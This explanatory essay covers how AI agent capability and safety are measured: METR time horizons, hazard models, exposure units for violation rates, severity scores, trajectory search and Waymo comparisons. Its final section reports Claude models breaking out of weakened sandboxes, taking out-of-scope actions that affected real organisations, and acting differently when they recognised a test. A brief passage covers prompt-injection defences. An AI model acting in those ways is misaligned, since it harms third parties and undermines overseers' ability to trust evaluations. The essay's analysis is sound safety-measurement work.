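Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In March, no task in the suite was longer than 30 hours. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a working week, and that the doubling time is now 3.6 months.

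A doubling time of 3.6 months means tenfold growth per year, while four months means eightfold growth. The difference in doubling time is weak evidence of an acceleration, because ErnestScribbler produced changes about as large by varying the analysis. Hours are also a poor measure of some of the work in the new suite. For example, METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI, and its staff judged none of them useful. A longer horizon on tasks with checkable answers does not show how soon models will design useful evaluations.

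Equal multiples of human time are not equal increases in difficulty for an AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) uses the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks to fit a flexible curve that converts human time into difficulty for an AI. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steady doubling time therefore does not show that the abilities of AI models grew by a constant amount in each period.

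Extrapolating METR's trend is also uncertain. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four reasonable trends that match the data about equally well but disagree strongly about the years ahead. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* makes a different objection, that using the same success rate at every task length probably underestimates how fast models approach human performance. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so an agent could match them there without succeeding half the time.

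### The ratio of the 80 percent to the 50 percent horizon

The same curve gives an 80 percent horizon, the task length at which it predicts an 80 percent success rate. Dividing this by the 50 percent horizon gives a dimensionless number. If the testers were twice as fast, both horizons would halve and the ratio would stay the same.

In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation of METR's data, in which an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human time. The hazard, the rate of failure among runs that have not yet failed, is a constant λ (lambda), and the probability of success on a task of length t is e^(−λt). Success falls to 80 percent at t = −ln 0.8 ÷ λ = 0.223/λ and to 50 percent at t = 0.693/λ. The first length is 0.32 times the second, whatever the value of λ. The second is the agent's half-life, so an agent that completes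 half of all four-hour tasks completes a quarter of all eight-hour tasks.

For METR's curve, which statisticians call log-logistic, 80 percent success requires (t/h)^β = 1/4, so the ratio t/h is (1/4)^(1/β), or 1/4 when the slope β is 1. The table compares these curves for an agent with a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours. It includes the Weibull curve, e^(−(t/s)^κ), where s sets the scale. When the shape κ (kappa) is below 1, the hazard falls as tasks get longer.

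| Curve | 80% horizon ÷ 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 0.32 | 77 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 0.15 | 36 minutes | 12 seconds |
| Log-logistic, slope 1 | 0.25 | 60 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| Log-logistic, slope 0.6 | 0.10 | 24 minutes | 7 seconds |

METR's original study found that 80 percent horizons were between a sixth and a quarter as long as 50 percent horizons, which corresponds to slopes between 0.77 and 1 in METR's formula. If the hazard of failure were constant, the 80 percent horizon would be about a third as long. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures in the March note imply an 80 percent horizon of about 70 minutes, roughly a tenth of its 12-hour 50 percent horizon.

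These ratios are weaker evidence about reliability than they seem, because METR derives both horizons from the same two-parameter curve. An agent that gets better at tasks it rarely solves can therefore end up with a shorter 80 percent horizon. The statistical model that best predicted results on unseen families of tasks used one slope for all agents, which fixes the ratio at about 1 to 5 for every agent. Correcting for errors in the human times also raises the ratio, because such errors lengthen the 50 percent horizons of the strongest models and shorten 80 percent horizons in general. With METR's correction, Claude Opus 4.6's 80 percent horizon is one sixth of its 50 percent horizon instead of one tenth.

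Moss found a larger effect, which arises because some tasks are harder for AI than others that take people equally long. The task length at which an agent solves 80 percent of tasks differs by about a factor of ten from the length at which it solves a task of typical difficulty 80 percent of the time.

The ratio is dimensionless, but an error that grows with task length still changes it. If the recorded time is c × tᵃ, the ratio is raised to the power a. In the example with the stronger testers, a is 2/3, so a true ratio of 0.25 would appear as 0.40, which is above the value for a constant hazard, although the agents' behaviour has not changed.

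METR does not report 99 percent horizons because, as the last column of the table shows, they range from 7 seconds to 3.5 minutes for curves that agree at 50 percent. METR estimates that measuring them would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1 percent of them faulty. If 2 percent of the tasks were impossible because of design errors, every model would seem to have a 99 percent horizon of zero.

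### A falling hazard or a mixture of tasks

Later analyses favoured curves that fall more slowly than a constant hazard rate allows. Fergus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves and found shape parameters between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models, and about 0.37 for people. In February 2026 Ord gave up the idea of a half-life and concluded that hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". If that is right, an agent that has worked for hours without a mistake is less likely to fail in the next hour than it was in the first, so a supervisor could concentrate on the beginning of the task.

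*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the curve cannot support this conclusion, because METR's data compare short tasks with different, longer tasks and do not follow the hazard through a single task. A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve, a possibility Ord mentioned in a footnote in 2025.

Suppose every task has a constant hazard. For half of the tasks the agent's half-life is 1 hour, and for the other half it is 16 hours. The table gives the success rates at four task lengths. The last column gives the rates if all tasks had the same constant hazard, chosen to match the overall rate at 1 hour.

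| Task length | Hard tasks | Easy tasks | All tasks | One constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 96% | 73% | 73% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 92% | 58% | 53% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 84% | 45% | 28% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 71% | 36% | 8% |

Almost all the hard tasks already fail at 4 hours, so at greater lengths the overall success rate mostly reflects the easy ones. It therefore falls much more slowly than a single constant hazard would predict. This makes the hazard seem to decline with length, although no task has a declining hazard.

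The log-logistic curve with slope 1 can arise in exactly this way. Suppose each task has its own constant hazard λ, and these hazards follow an exponential distribution with density h × e^(−hλ). The average success rate at length t is then

∫ e^(−λt) × h × e^(−hλ) dλ = h ÷ (h + t) = 1 ÷ (1 + t/h),

which is METR's curve with β = 1. A different mixture of constant hazards produces the curve for any slope below 1.

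Zhao generalises this with a model in which a task's success probability is

p = e^(−Z × (t/s)^k),

where Z is the difficulty of the task and s sets the scale of time. The hazard within a task falls if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. In this model, a log-logistic curve with slope β can come from any k that is at least β. With a slope of 0.8, for example, k could be 0.8, 1 or 2, and the three curves would be identical.

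A ratio of the two horizons above 1/4 therefore shows that the hazard within tasks is rising. If the ratio is below 1/4, the slope is below 1, but the hazard could be falling, constant or rising, and no ratio can show that it is falling. In one of Zhao's simulations, every task had a constant hazard, yet an ordinary Weibull fit gave a shape of 0.53, which looks like a steeply falling hazard.

### When repeated runs all succeed

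Running an agent several times on the same task can separate the two explanations. Suppose an agent completes half of a set of tasks on average. If it has an even chance on every task, it succeeds on both of two runs 25 percent of the time and on all of four runs about 6 percent of the time. If it always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others, both figures are 50 percent. This difference matters to a user who needs the agent to work every time.

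In Zhao's model, the probability that two runs of one task both succeed is

p² = e^(−2Z × (t/s)^k) = e^(−Z × (2^(1/k) × t/s)^k).

The probability that two runs on a task both succeed equals the probability that one run succeeds on an equally difficult task that is 2^(1/k) times as long. With a constant hazard (k = 1), two runs on a four-hour task both succeed as often as one run on an eight-hour task. The equivalent length is 5.7 hours with k = 2 and 9.5 hours with k = 0.8. In the example with easy and hard tasks, two runs both succeed on 36 percent of the four-hour tasks. This matches the single-run success rate at eight hours, which correctly indicates a constant hazard. If all four-hour tasks had been equally difficult, both runs would have succeeded only 20 percent of the time.

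METR's public data contain such repeated runs. Nguyen and Fithian observed that a model's runs on a task all succeeded or all failed in 83 percent of cases, compared with about 60 percent if the runs were independent. In another analysis that Zhao cites, the 50 percent horizon for a single run was 2.3 to 2.4 times as long as the horizon for four successes in four runs. In Zhao's model this ratio is 4^(1/k), so k is about 1.6 and the hazard rises.

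Zhao applied the method to two releases of METR's data, with 170 and 228 tasks, and calculated a 95 percent interval for each model's k. No interval in the main analyses lay entirely below 1, so they provide no evidence of a falling hazard. For leading models, those with horizons of at least 100 minutes, the interval lay entirely above 1 for all five models in the older release and nine of ten in the newer one.

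However, this second result depends on how METR obtained its human times. When Zhao used only tasks that people had completed while being timed, the interval lay above 1 for three of the five models in the older release and for none of the ten in the newer one. Errors in the times or differences between the two groups of tasks could explain the change, but the data do not show which does.

The method also assumes that runs of the same task are independent, apart from sharing its difficulty. Runs that start together may share a fault in the computer system and fail together, which makes k look too large. When Zhao compared only runs from different batches, all five models in the older release still had intervals above 1. In the newer release, only five leading models had enough data, and three of those had intervals above 1. The method also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the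 same at every length.

### The same steps inside a longer task

Even if all these conditions hold, k describes the hazard within a task only under what Zhao calls the prefix assumption, which requires the first hour of an eight-hour task to be as hard for the agent as a complete one-hour task. If longer tasks are harder from the start, for example because their instructions are longer, the success rate can fall steeply with task length even though the hazard within each task is constant.

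An evaluator usually can't detect such a problem from results that record only whether an agent finished. Zhao proves that whenever success falls with task length, one can construct a model that satisfies the prefix assumption and gives exactly the same results. To test the assumption, an evaluator has to check the agent's work at a fixed point and compare tasks that begin identically.

Zhao built such tasks from simple arithmetic. The model receives a starting number and two lists. At each step, it multiplies the current number by the next entry in one list and adds the next entry in the other. It must report every result. A 24-step task consists of the first 24 steps of a 48-step task, so the right answers for those steps are the same. Each of the four experiments used 100 new tasks and ran each one eight times at each length. Three experiments tested Qwen3-8B and one tested the larger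 gpt-oss-20b. Zhao registered the designs and the planned tests in advance.

In the pilot, Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48, a drop of 15.5 percentage points. Accuracy on those steps was lower in the longer version for 65 of the 100 tasks, higher for 17 and the same for 18. The table gives the drop in accuracy on the shared steps in each experiment. The second experiment used two settings for how randomly the model chooses its words.

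| Experiment | Steps compared | Drop in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, Qwen3-8B | 24 alone or within 48 | 15.5 | 10.7–20.1 |
| Replication, same setting | 24 alone or within 48 | 14.0 | 9.8–18.4 |
| Replication, recommended setting | 24 alone or within 48 | 12.8 | 8.3–17.6 |
| Search for the cause, Qwen3-8B | 24 alone or within 48 | 9.5 | 5.1–14.1 |
| Second model, gpt-oss-20b | 48 alone or within 96 | 31.5 | 26.0–36.7 |

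With the recommended setting, most of the longer task's extra mistakes came just before the step where the shorter task ends. Of the runs still correct after step 18, 1.8 percent failed in steps 19 to 24 when the task ended at step 24, compared with 13.4 percent when it continued to step 48.

To find the cause, Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the long lists but asked for only the first 24 results. Accuracy was 11.5 points lower than with short lists and the same request, although the long lists added only 144 tokens to the prompt. Asking for all 48 results lowered accuracy by another 1.3 points, too little to distinguish from zero. The instruction to stop at step 24 may have raised accuracy slightly, by 3.3 points, which is why the total drop was only 9.5 points.

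For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half of the drop, and asking for more results had a clear effect of its own. Zhao counted 69 of the 800 long runs as failures because they gave no readable answer, which may explain part of that effect. Even if all 69 had been correct on the shared steps, the total drop would have been at least 22.8 points.

Comparing two halves of the same run also tests the hazard without the prefix assumption. If the hazard is constant or falling, a run that has completed 24 of 48 steps should have at least as good a chance of completing the rest as it had of completing the first 24. In the pilot, the share of runs that got all 48 steps right was 49.5 percentage points below the minimum this implies, so mistakes accumulated faster in the second half on at least some of the tasks. The same pattern appeared in the other three experiments.

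Methods that use only the final outcome exaggerated this rise. In the replication with the recommended setting, one such method estimated k at 7.45, but gave 4.20 when applied to checkpoints within the runs. Zhao does not rely on the exact size of the gap, because the final-outcome estimate tends to be too high in simulations. But the gap is in the direction one would expect if longer tasks are harder from the start.

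The experiments used two fairly small models and one kind of arithmetic, so they show that the prefix assumption can fail but don't establish that it fails in METR's suite. We don't yet know whether software tasks that take people longer also give an agent more material at the start. Evaluators who already repeat their runs could find out by recording whether the work is still correct at fixed checkpoints and by running some tasks at two lengths.

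Users may be able to reduce failures by dividing a long task into shorter ones. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct 24th result, its failure rate in each block of six steps fell to between 1.4 and 4.6 percent, about the same as in the first 24 steps of a short task. In ordinary use, someone would first have to check that the intermediate result is correct.

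## Rates of unsafe behaviour in agents that run for different lengths

An agent can finish its task and still break a rule, for example by reading a file it has no permission to open. Evaluators usually report such violations as a percentage, dividing the count by the exposure, which is how much opportunity the agent had to break a rule. A percentage has no units, but it means little unless they state the exposure. "3 percent" may mean 3 violations per 100 runs or 3 per 100 actions, and a single run can contain hundreds of actions.

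### From one action to a whole run

Suppose an agent has a 0.1 percent chance of breaking a rule at each action. If the actions are independent, the chance of at least one violation in n actions is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 2 percent for a run of 20 actions and 39 percent for a run of 500. A customer who uses the agent for 500-action runs would therefore see violations in about 20 times the share of runs reported by a developer who tested it on 20-action runs.

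However, an agent's actions are often not independent. An agent that has misread its instructions keeps acting on the misreading, and one that has found a password may use it repeatedly. Tasks also differ in how much they tempt the agent. Suppose that only one task in 20 gives the agent any reason to break a rule, and that its chance of doing so on those tasks is 2 percent per action. The average over all tasks is still 0.1 percent per action, but only about 5 percent of runs could include a violation, however long they were. If the chance were 0.1 percent per action on every task and actions were independent, almost all very long runs would include one.

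| | All tasks equally risky | One task in 20 risky |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance per action | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Runs of 20 actions with a violation | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| Runs of 500 actions with a violation | 39% | 5.0% |
| Average violations per affected run of 500 actions | 1.3 | 10 |

A test with short runs could hardly show which column applies, because it would need tens of thousands of runs to tell 2.0 percent from 1.7 percent. Without knowing how violations cluster, we can only say that between 0.1 and 50 percent of the long runs will contain a violation. The upper limit, 500 times 0.1 percent, applies if no run has more than one violation. Both limits assume that the chance of a violation per action stays the same in longer runs, but the hazard models for task length suggest that it may not.

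*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent safety, emphasises measuring the process, such as how often an agent violates constraints, as well as the outcome. Reporting a rate per action and a rate per run from the same test is a simple way to follow that advice, and it also shows whether violations are concentrated in a few runs. If 0.1 percent of actions and 5 percent of 500-action runs contain a violation, the affected runs must average ten violations each. A supervisor could prevent most of these by stopping each run at its first violation.

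### What each exposure rewards

Two agents each do the same 100 tasks, and each task would take a person 4 hours. Agent A uses 50 actions and 20,000 tokens per task and breaks a rule in 6 runs. Agent B takes smaller steps, using 200 actions and 40,000 tokens per task, and breaks a rule in 8 runs. No run has more than one violation.

| Exposure | A | B | Lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per 100 runs | 6 | 8 | A |
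| Per 1,000 actions | 1.2 | 0.4 | B |
| Per million tokens | 3 | 2 | B |
| Per 100 hours of human work replaced | 1.5 | 2 | A |

Splitting the same work into more harmless steps lowers an agent's rate of unsafe behaviour per action without making anyone safer, much as a robot's collision rate per time step falls when the steps get shorter. Long-winded reasoning does the same to a rate per token. A rate per run avoids this problem, but it favours agents that stop early and counts a run of 20 actions the same as a run of 500.

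Some evaluators count scenarios, the situations they designed for a test. The result then depends on how many times they run each one. If an agent misbehaves in 5 percent of runs, and a scenario counts as failed when the agent misbehaves in any of four runs, about 19 percent of scenarios will fail, assuming the runs are independent.

Unsafe behaviour can also be counted per hour of human work replaced, which is the unit closest to what a customer buys. Padding a run with extra steps doesn't change this rate, and an agent can't get a low rate by doing nothing, just as a robot can't when its collisions are counted per delivery. But the evaluator has to decide whether a failed task counts as replaced work, and all the uncertainty in METR's figures for how long tasks take people carries over to the hours.

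Evaluators can also divide the number of unsafe actions by the number of occasions on which an agent could have gone wrong. Opening a thousand harmless files would not lower a rate based on opportunities to read a secret one, but someone has to identify those opportunities. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes a measure of this kind, the Tool Dexterity Index. It gives an agent 1 point for the best use of a tool, −1 for misuse and −0.5 for ignoring a better tool, then divides the total by the number of opportunities to use tools. The index lets good actions cancel bad ones, so an agent that makes one correct payment and one unauthorised payment could score 0, even though the first does not make up for the second.

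The right measure of exposure depends on the decision. A company with a fixed amount of work to do needs the rate of violations per hour of work. An engineer building a monitor that checks every action needs the rate per action, because it determines how often the alarm should go off.

### Probability times severity

A rate also treats a misplaced file like a stolen database. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow a remedy from safety engineering, where risk is the probability of a failure multiplied by how bad it is. Their safety score is

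1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those tasks).

Exposure is measured in tasks. A language model reads the record of each task, looks for broken rules and rates the severity of each violation as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1). A task with several violations gets the weight of the worst one.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as searching the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent can change bookings and pay refunds. Each agent attempted each task five times. The airline rules covered unauthorised changes, wrong amounts of money, identity checks, and customers who try to get round company policy.

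Recent leading models broke these rules much less often than older ones, and most of the remaining violations were of low or medium severity. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations. The safety score improved more clearly than overall reliability, which rose only a little over 24 months even though the models became much more accurate.

The overall reliability score averages how consistently an agent behaves, how well it copes with disturbances, and how well its stated confidence predicts success, but it leaves out safety. Rabanser and colleagues explain that an average could hide an agent that is safe 99 percent of the time and catastrophic in the remaining 1 percent. If safety were a fourth equal part of the score, such an agent would score only 0.0025 points out of 1 lower than a perfectly safe one. They recommend a separate, hard constraint against any decline in safety.

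The same objection applies to the safety score, which is itself an average. An agent with a high-severity violation in 1 percent of its tasks scores 0.99, and so does an agent with a trivial violation in 4 percent. Because "high" is the top of the scale, a mistake that costs a thousand dollars can have the same weight as one that costs a million.

The order of low, medium and high is plausible, but nothing in the data shows that four low violations are as bad as one high one. In measurement theory, the ratings form an ordinal scale, but the score treats them as a ratio scale. The choice of weights can therefore change which agent looks safer. Suppose agent A has a low-severity violation in 10 percent of its tasks and agent B has a high-severity one in 2 percent. With the published weights, A scores 0.975 and B scores 0.98. If the weights were 0.01, 0.1 and 1, which keep the same order, A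 would score 0.999 and B would still score 0.98. An evaluator can avoid choosing weights by reporting a rate for each level of severity, as Rabanser and colleagues also do for the airline tasks.

They also report the average severity separately, but it can rise even when an agent becomes safer. If an agent has 8 low-severity and 2 high-severity violations in 100 tasks, their average severity is 0.4. If its developer eliminates all the low-severity ones, the average rises to 1, while the combined score correctly improves from 0.96 to 0.98.

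The language model that judges the records can also be wrong, which Rabanser and colleagues list as a limitation. False alarms matter most when violations are rare. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 0.5 percent of its tasks, and the judge detects 90 percent of these violations but also flags 1 percent of the harmless tasks. The measured rate is then about 1.4 percent, and more than two thirds of the flagged tasks are harmless. Other researchers had also found faults in 24 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks, and almost every agent's safety score improved when Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

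Five attempts at 26 tasks make 130 runs. An agent with a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic violation in each run would commit none in 130 runs about 27 percent of the time. The test can therefore rank agents by their common mistakes, but it provides little information about rare disasters. Aviation regulators, by contrast, aim for at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

### Searching for unlikely behaviour

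An evaluator with access to the model's probabilities can look for rare behaviour directly, without running the agent more often. A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each according to the probabilities it assigns to the possible next tokens. Many safety tests use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, but deployed agents usually choose partly at random, so they can do things these tests never show.

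*Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called BOA that searches through an agent's possible trajectories, which are sequences of text, actions and replies from the environment. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote. The environment's replies do not lower it, because the method treats them as fixed once the agent has acted.

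The search has to ignore trajectories that are too unlikely to matter, but a fixed cut-off would depend on length. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a trajectory of 20 tokens has a probability of 12 percent, and one of 500 tokens about 1 in 10²³. A cut-off of one in a million would exclude every trajectory longer than 131 tokens, however ordinary. Lin and colleagues therefore use a threshold that falls with length:

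threshold(n) = ε × L(n).

To find L(n), one takes the agent's trajectories with at least n tokens and averages the probability of their first n tokens. The evaluator chooses ε, a small number such as 0.01. A trajectory is "in budget" if its probability is at least the threshold for its length, and the safety score is

total probability of safe in-budget trajectories ÷ total probability of all in-budget trajectories.

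A score of 1 means that the agent does nothing unsafe within the budget.

The threshold removes the crudest effect of length but not all of it, as a calculation that is not in the paper shows. Suppose the model chooses at every token between a usual option with probability 0.9 and an unusual one with probability 0.1. The average probability of a token it writes is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so L(n) is 0.82ⁿ. The few trajectories that almost always take the usual option contribute most of L(n). An ordinary trajectory of 100 tokens contains ten unusual ones, and its probability is about 300,000 times smaller than L(100). With ε at 0.01, a trajectory of 100 tokens is in budget only if it has at most six unusual tokens.

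| Length in tokens | Most unusual tokens allowed | Share of the agent's trajectories in budget |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 68% |
| 100 | 6 | 12% |
| 500 | 23 | less than 0.01% |

Long trajectories therefore count for less than their actual frequency. Suppose an agent refuses a harmful request in 20 tokens half the time and carries it out in 100 tokens the other half. Its safety score would be 0.68 ÷ (0.68 + 0.12), or about 0.85, although it is safe in only 50 percent of cases. A threshold based on the average log probability would follow ordinary trajectories more closely. An evaluator who keeps the published threshold should at least report how much of the agent's total probability is in budget.

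In their experiments, Lin and colleagues report the share of trajectories explored by BOA that a judge labelled safe, not the score in the definition. They do not weight the trajectories by probability. Since the search moves towards branches that look dangerous, this share is not the chance that a user will see safe behaviour.

The paper tested four open models, two sizes each of Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5, on 72 prompts from an existing benchmark. The sample deliberately mixed prompts on which greedy decoding was safe for all four models, unsafe for all four, or safe for only some. The paper describes six prompts from each of eight risk categories, which would make 48, and does not explain the difference.

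The larger Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 0.88 on the prompts where greedy decoding found nothing wrong, so BOA found unsafe trajectories that the usual test missed. Over all prompts, this model scored 0.52 and the larger Qwen model 0.53. On the prompts where the models disagreed, the larger Qwen model scored 0.55 and the smallest Llama model 0.18.

BOA can also compare defences on one scale. On seven cases of prompt injection, where text from an outside source tries to give the agent new instructions, a warning written against such text raised the smallest Llama model's score from 0.40 to 0.83. A general safety reminder lowered that model's score to 0.33 but helped the other three models. Seven cases are too few to show that either result would hold for other attacks.

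Each search had a time limit of 600 seconds per prompt. BOA generated about 92,900 tokens per prompt for the smallest model, more than 80 times the 1,100 it generated for the largest. Lin and colleagues attribute the high number mostly to invalid commands, after which the small model tried again. Invalid commands count as safe because they never reach the environment, which favours models that make more of these errors. The small model still had the lowest score, so this bias probably doesn't change the ranking. But the amount of search is also a form of exposure, and a score based on 1,100 tokens leaves far more of a model's behaviour unexplored than one based on 92,900.

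### Injury crashes per mile

Crashes by driverless cars can be counted per mile driven, a measure that does not depend on how the software works and also applies to human drivers. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several US cities, reports its injury crashes per mile as a ratio to the human rate. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026) reports that the company's cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles up to June 2026. That is a ratio of 0.18, which would be the same if distance were measured in kilometres.

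The main difficulty is finding a comparable human crash rate. Busy city streets have more crashes per mile than quiet suburbs, and freeways have fewer. Waymo calculates the human rate from police records and traffic counts for the same types of road in the areas where it operates, and gives more weight to the parts of a city where its cars drive most. The comparison counts vehicles involved in crashes instead of crashes, because a collision between two cars is one crash but should count in both cars' records.

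The human rate also needs a correction for unreported crashes. US safety officials estimate that about 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to police, while Waymo has to report its own. Dividing the human rate by 0.68 corrects for this and raises the rate by nearly half. The correction may look arbitrary, but without it a ratio of 0.18 would become 0.26. Waymo would still have fewer crashes than human drivers, but the reduction would be 74 percent instead of 82 percent.

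The comparison matches roads and places, but not the weather or the time of day. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers and cars without modern brakes, so a sober taxi driver in a new car would be harder to beat. The average is the right comparison if Waymo's cars replace a typical mix of drivers, but if they replace taxis, they should be compared with the taxi driver. Waymo also does the analysis itself, although much of the underlying crash data is public.

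Deaths are too rare to measure here, although injury crashes are common enough. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would be expected to have about three in 270 million miles. An 82 percent reduction in injuries therefore does not establish the same reduction in deaths. The total also combines years of different software, so a new version could drive worse without changing the average much. The problem is more serious for language models, because developers replace them every few months and each new model starts with no record.

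To compute an equivalent ratio for office agents, evaluators would need to know how often human employees exceed their permissions on the same tasks. Without that rate, they can compare agents only with one another.

### Rates for a common mix of tasks

A region with many pensioners can have a higher death rate than a younger region even if its death rate is lower at every age. Epidemiologists correct for this with standardisation, which calculates what each region's rate would be if both had the same mix of ages. The same method works for agents, with kinds of task in place of ages.

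Suppose two companies each record 1,000 tasks done by an agent. Agent A mostly edits documents, and agent B mostly administers servers, where there are more ways to do something forbidden.

| Kind of task | A: violations ÷ tasks | A: rate | B: violations ÷ tasks | B: rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing documents | 9 ÷ 900 | 1% | 1 ÷ 200 | 0.5% |
| Administering servers | 10 ÷ 100 | 10% | 64 ÷ 800 | 8% |
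| All tasks | 19 ÷ 1,000 | 1.9% | 65 ÷ 1,000 | 6.5% |

Agent B has more than three times A's overall rate but a lower rate on both kinds of task. We standardise by choosing a common mix of tasks, such as half of each kind, and averaging each agent's rates with those weights. A's standardised rate is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5 percent, and B's is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 8 = 4.25 percent.

In this example B has the lower overall rate with any mix of tasks, because its rate is lower for both kinds. If B's rate for editing were 2 percent instead of 0.5, the ranking would depend on the mix. B would have 5 percent against A's 5.5 if half the tasks were editing, but 2.6 percent against A's 1.9 if nine tenths were. The mix should therefore come from the intended use, and an evaluator should publish the separate rates so that users can apply their own mix.

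When an agent has done few tasks of some kind, evaluators can reverse the calculation, as epidemiologists often do. They use rates from a reference group to predict the number of events for the agent's own mix of tasks, then divide the actual number by the prediction. Waymo's comparison works much like this, with human drivers as the reference group and the roads Waymo drives on as the mix.

Such ratios can safely be compared with 1 but not with each other. Suppose human staff break a rule in 1 percent of editing tasks and 5 percent of server tasks. With A's mix of tasks they would have 9 + 5 = 14 violations, so A's ratio is 19 ÷ 14, or 1.36. With B's mix they would have 2 + 40 = 42, so B's ratio is 65 ÷ 42, or 1.55. B again looks worse, although it still breaks the rule less often in both kinds of task. For the same reason, if two driverless-car companies each publish a ratio to human drivers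 on their own roads, the company with the lower ratio may not have the safer cars.

Standardisation cannot make up for missing data. Agent A's rate of 10 percent is based on 100 tasks, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 18 percent. If A had never administered a server, no reweighting could show how it would behave when doing so.

Comparing agents within groups of runs that have the same number of actions can hide risk, because the agent partly determines how many actions it takes. An agent that takes 500 actions to search a company's files, when 50 would do, creates additional risk, which would be missed if its run were compared only with other 500-action runs. Grouping runs by something fixed before they start, such as the time a person needs for the task, avoids this problem.

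### Which published rates can be compared

Developers of language models publish many rates of unsafe behaviour, with different exposures. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model works in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to keep it away from other systems. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39 percent for Claude Mythos 5.

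If the three models faced the same scenarios equally often, exposure cancels out in the ratio of their rates, and Mythos 5.2's rate of unsafe behaviour is about a thirteenth of Mythos 5's. The gap between 3.1 and 3.3 percent could be due to chance, since with 1,000 independent scenarios per model, chance alone could produce a difference of 1.5 percentage points in either direction. Reliably detecting a true difference of 0.2 points would take about 120,000 scenarios per model.

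Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports another figure for Mythos 5, from a UK AI Security Institute test in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, or 21 percent, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. It had internet access and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic uses for general release. This figure is not comparable with the 39 percent because it is a rate per run, the model had different opportunities for violations, and a violation meant something more serious. The result is also compatible with a rate anywhere from 11 to 35 percent on that test.

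Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much the choice of denominator can change a rate. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three cases of unauthorised access to outside systems. It later found a fourth in transcripts that the first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no further case as severe. Three cases in 141,000 transcripts is a rate of one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,600 times lower, mainly because most of the added transcripts gave the model little or no opportunity for such an incident.

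The narrower count better shows what happens when a model gets internet access in such a test. All four incidents occurred in tests built by one outside partner, where a configuration error had connected the model to the internet even though it had been told it was in a simulation. The incidents are therefore not independent, and a rate based on them reflects that faulty set-up more than Claude's behaviour in general.

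Anthropic also reports that one group of unwanted actions by Claude Mythos 5.1, all aimed at completing the user's task, occurred in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions. A completion is a single response from the model, and an agent can produce hundreds of them in one run. At 0.01 percent per completion, about 3 percent of runs with 300 completions would contain such an action if completions were independent. The figure looks 300 times smaller than the sandbox result for Mythos 5.2, but the rates of misbehaviour per run could be the same. They could also differ greatly, because ordinary users rarely set up situations designed to tempt the model.

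Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* warns that one of its measured rates may be higher in other deployments, such as those where a cover-up is a more obvious option.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a measure in which an investigator examines a model's internal activity and a judge scores the findings. In 43 percent of the audit transcripts of Mythos 5.2, the judge concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. The share was 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Claude Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic does little to estimate how much this awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction.

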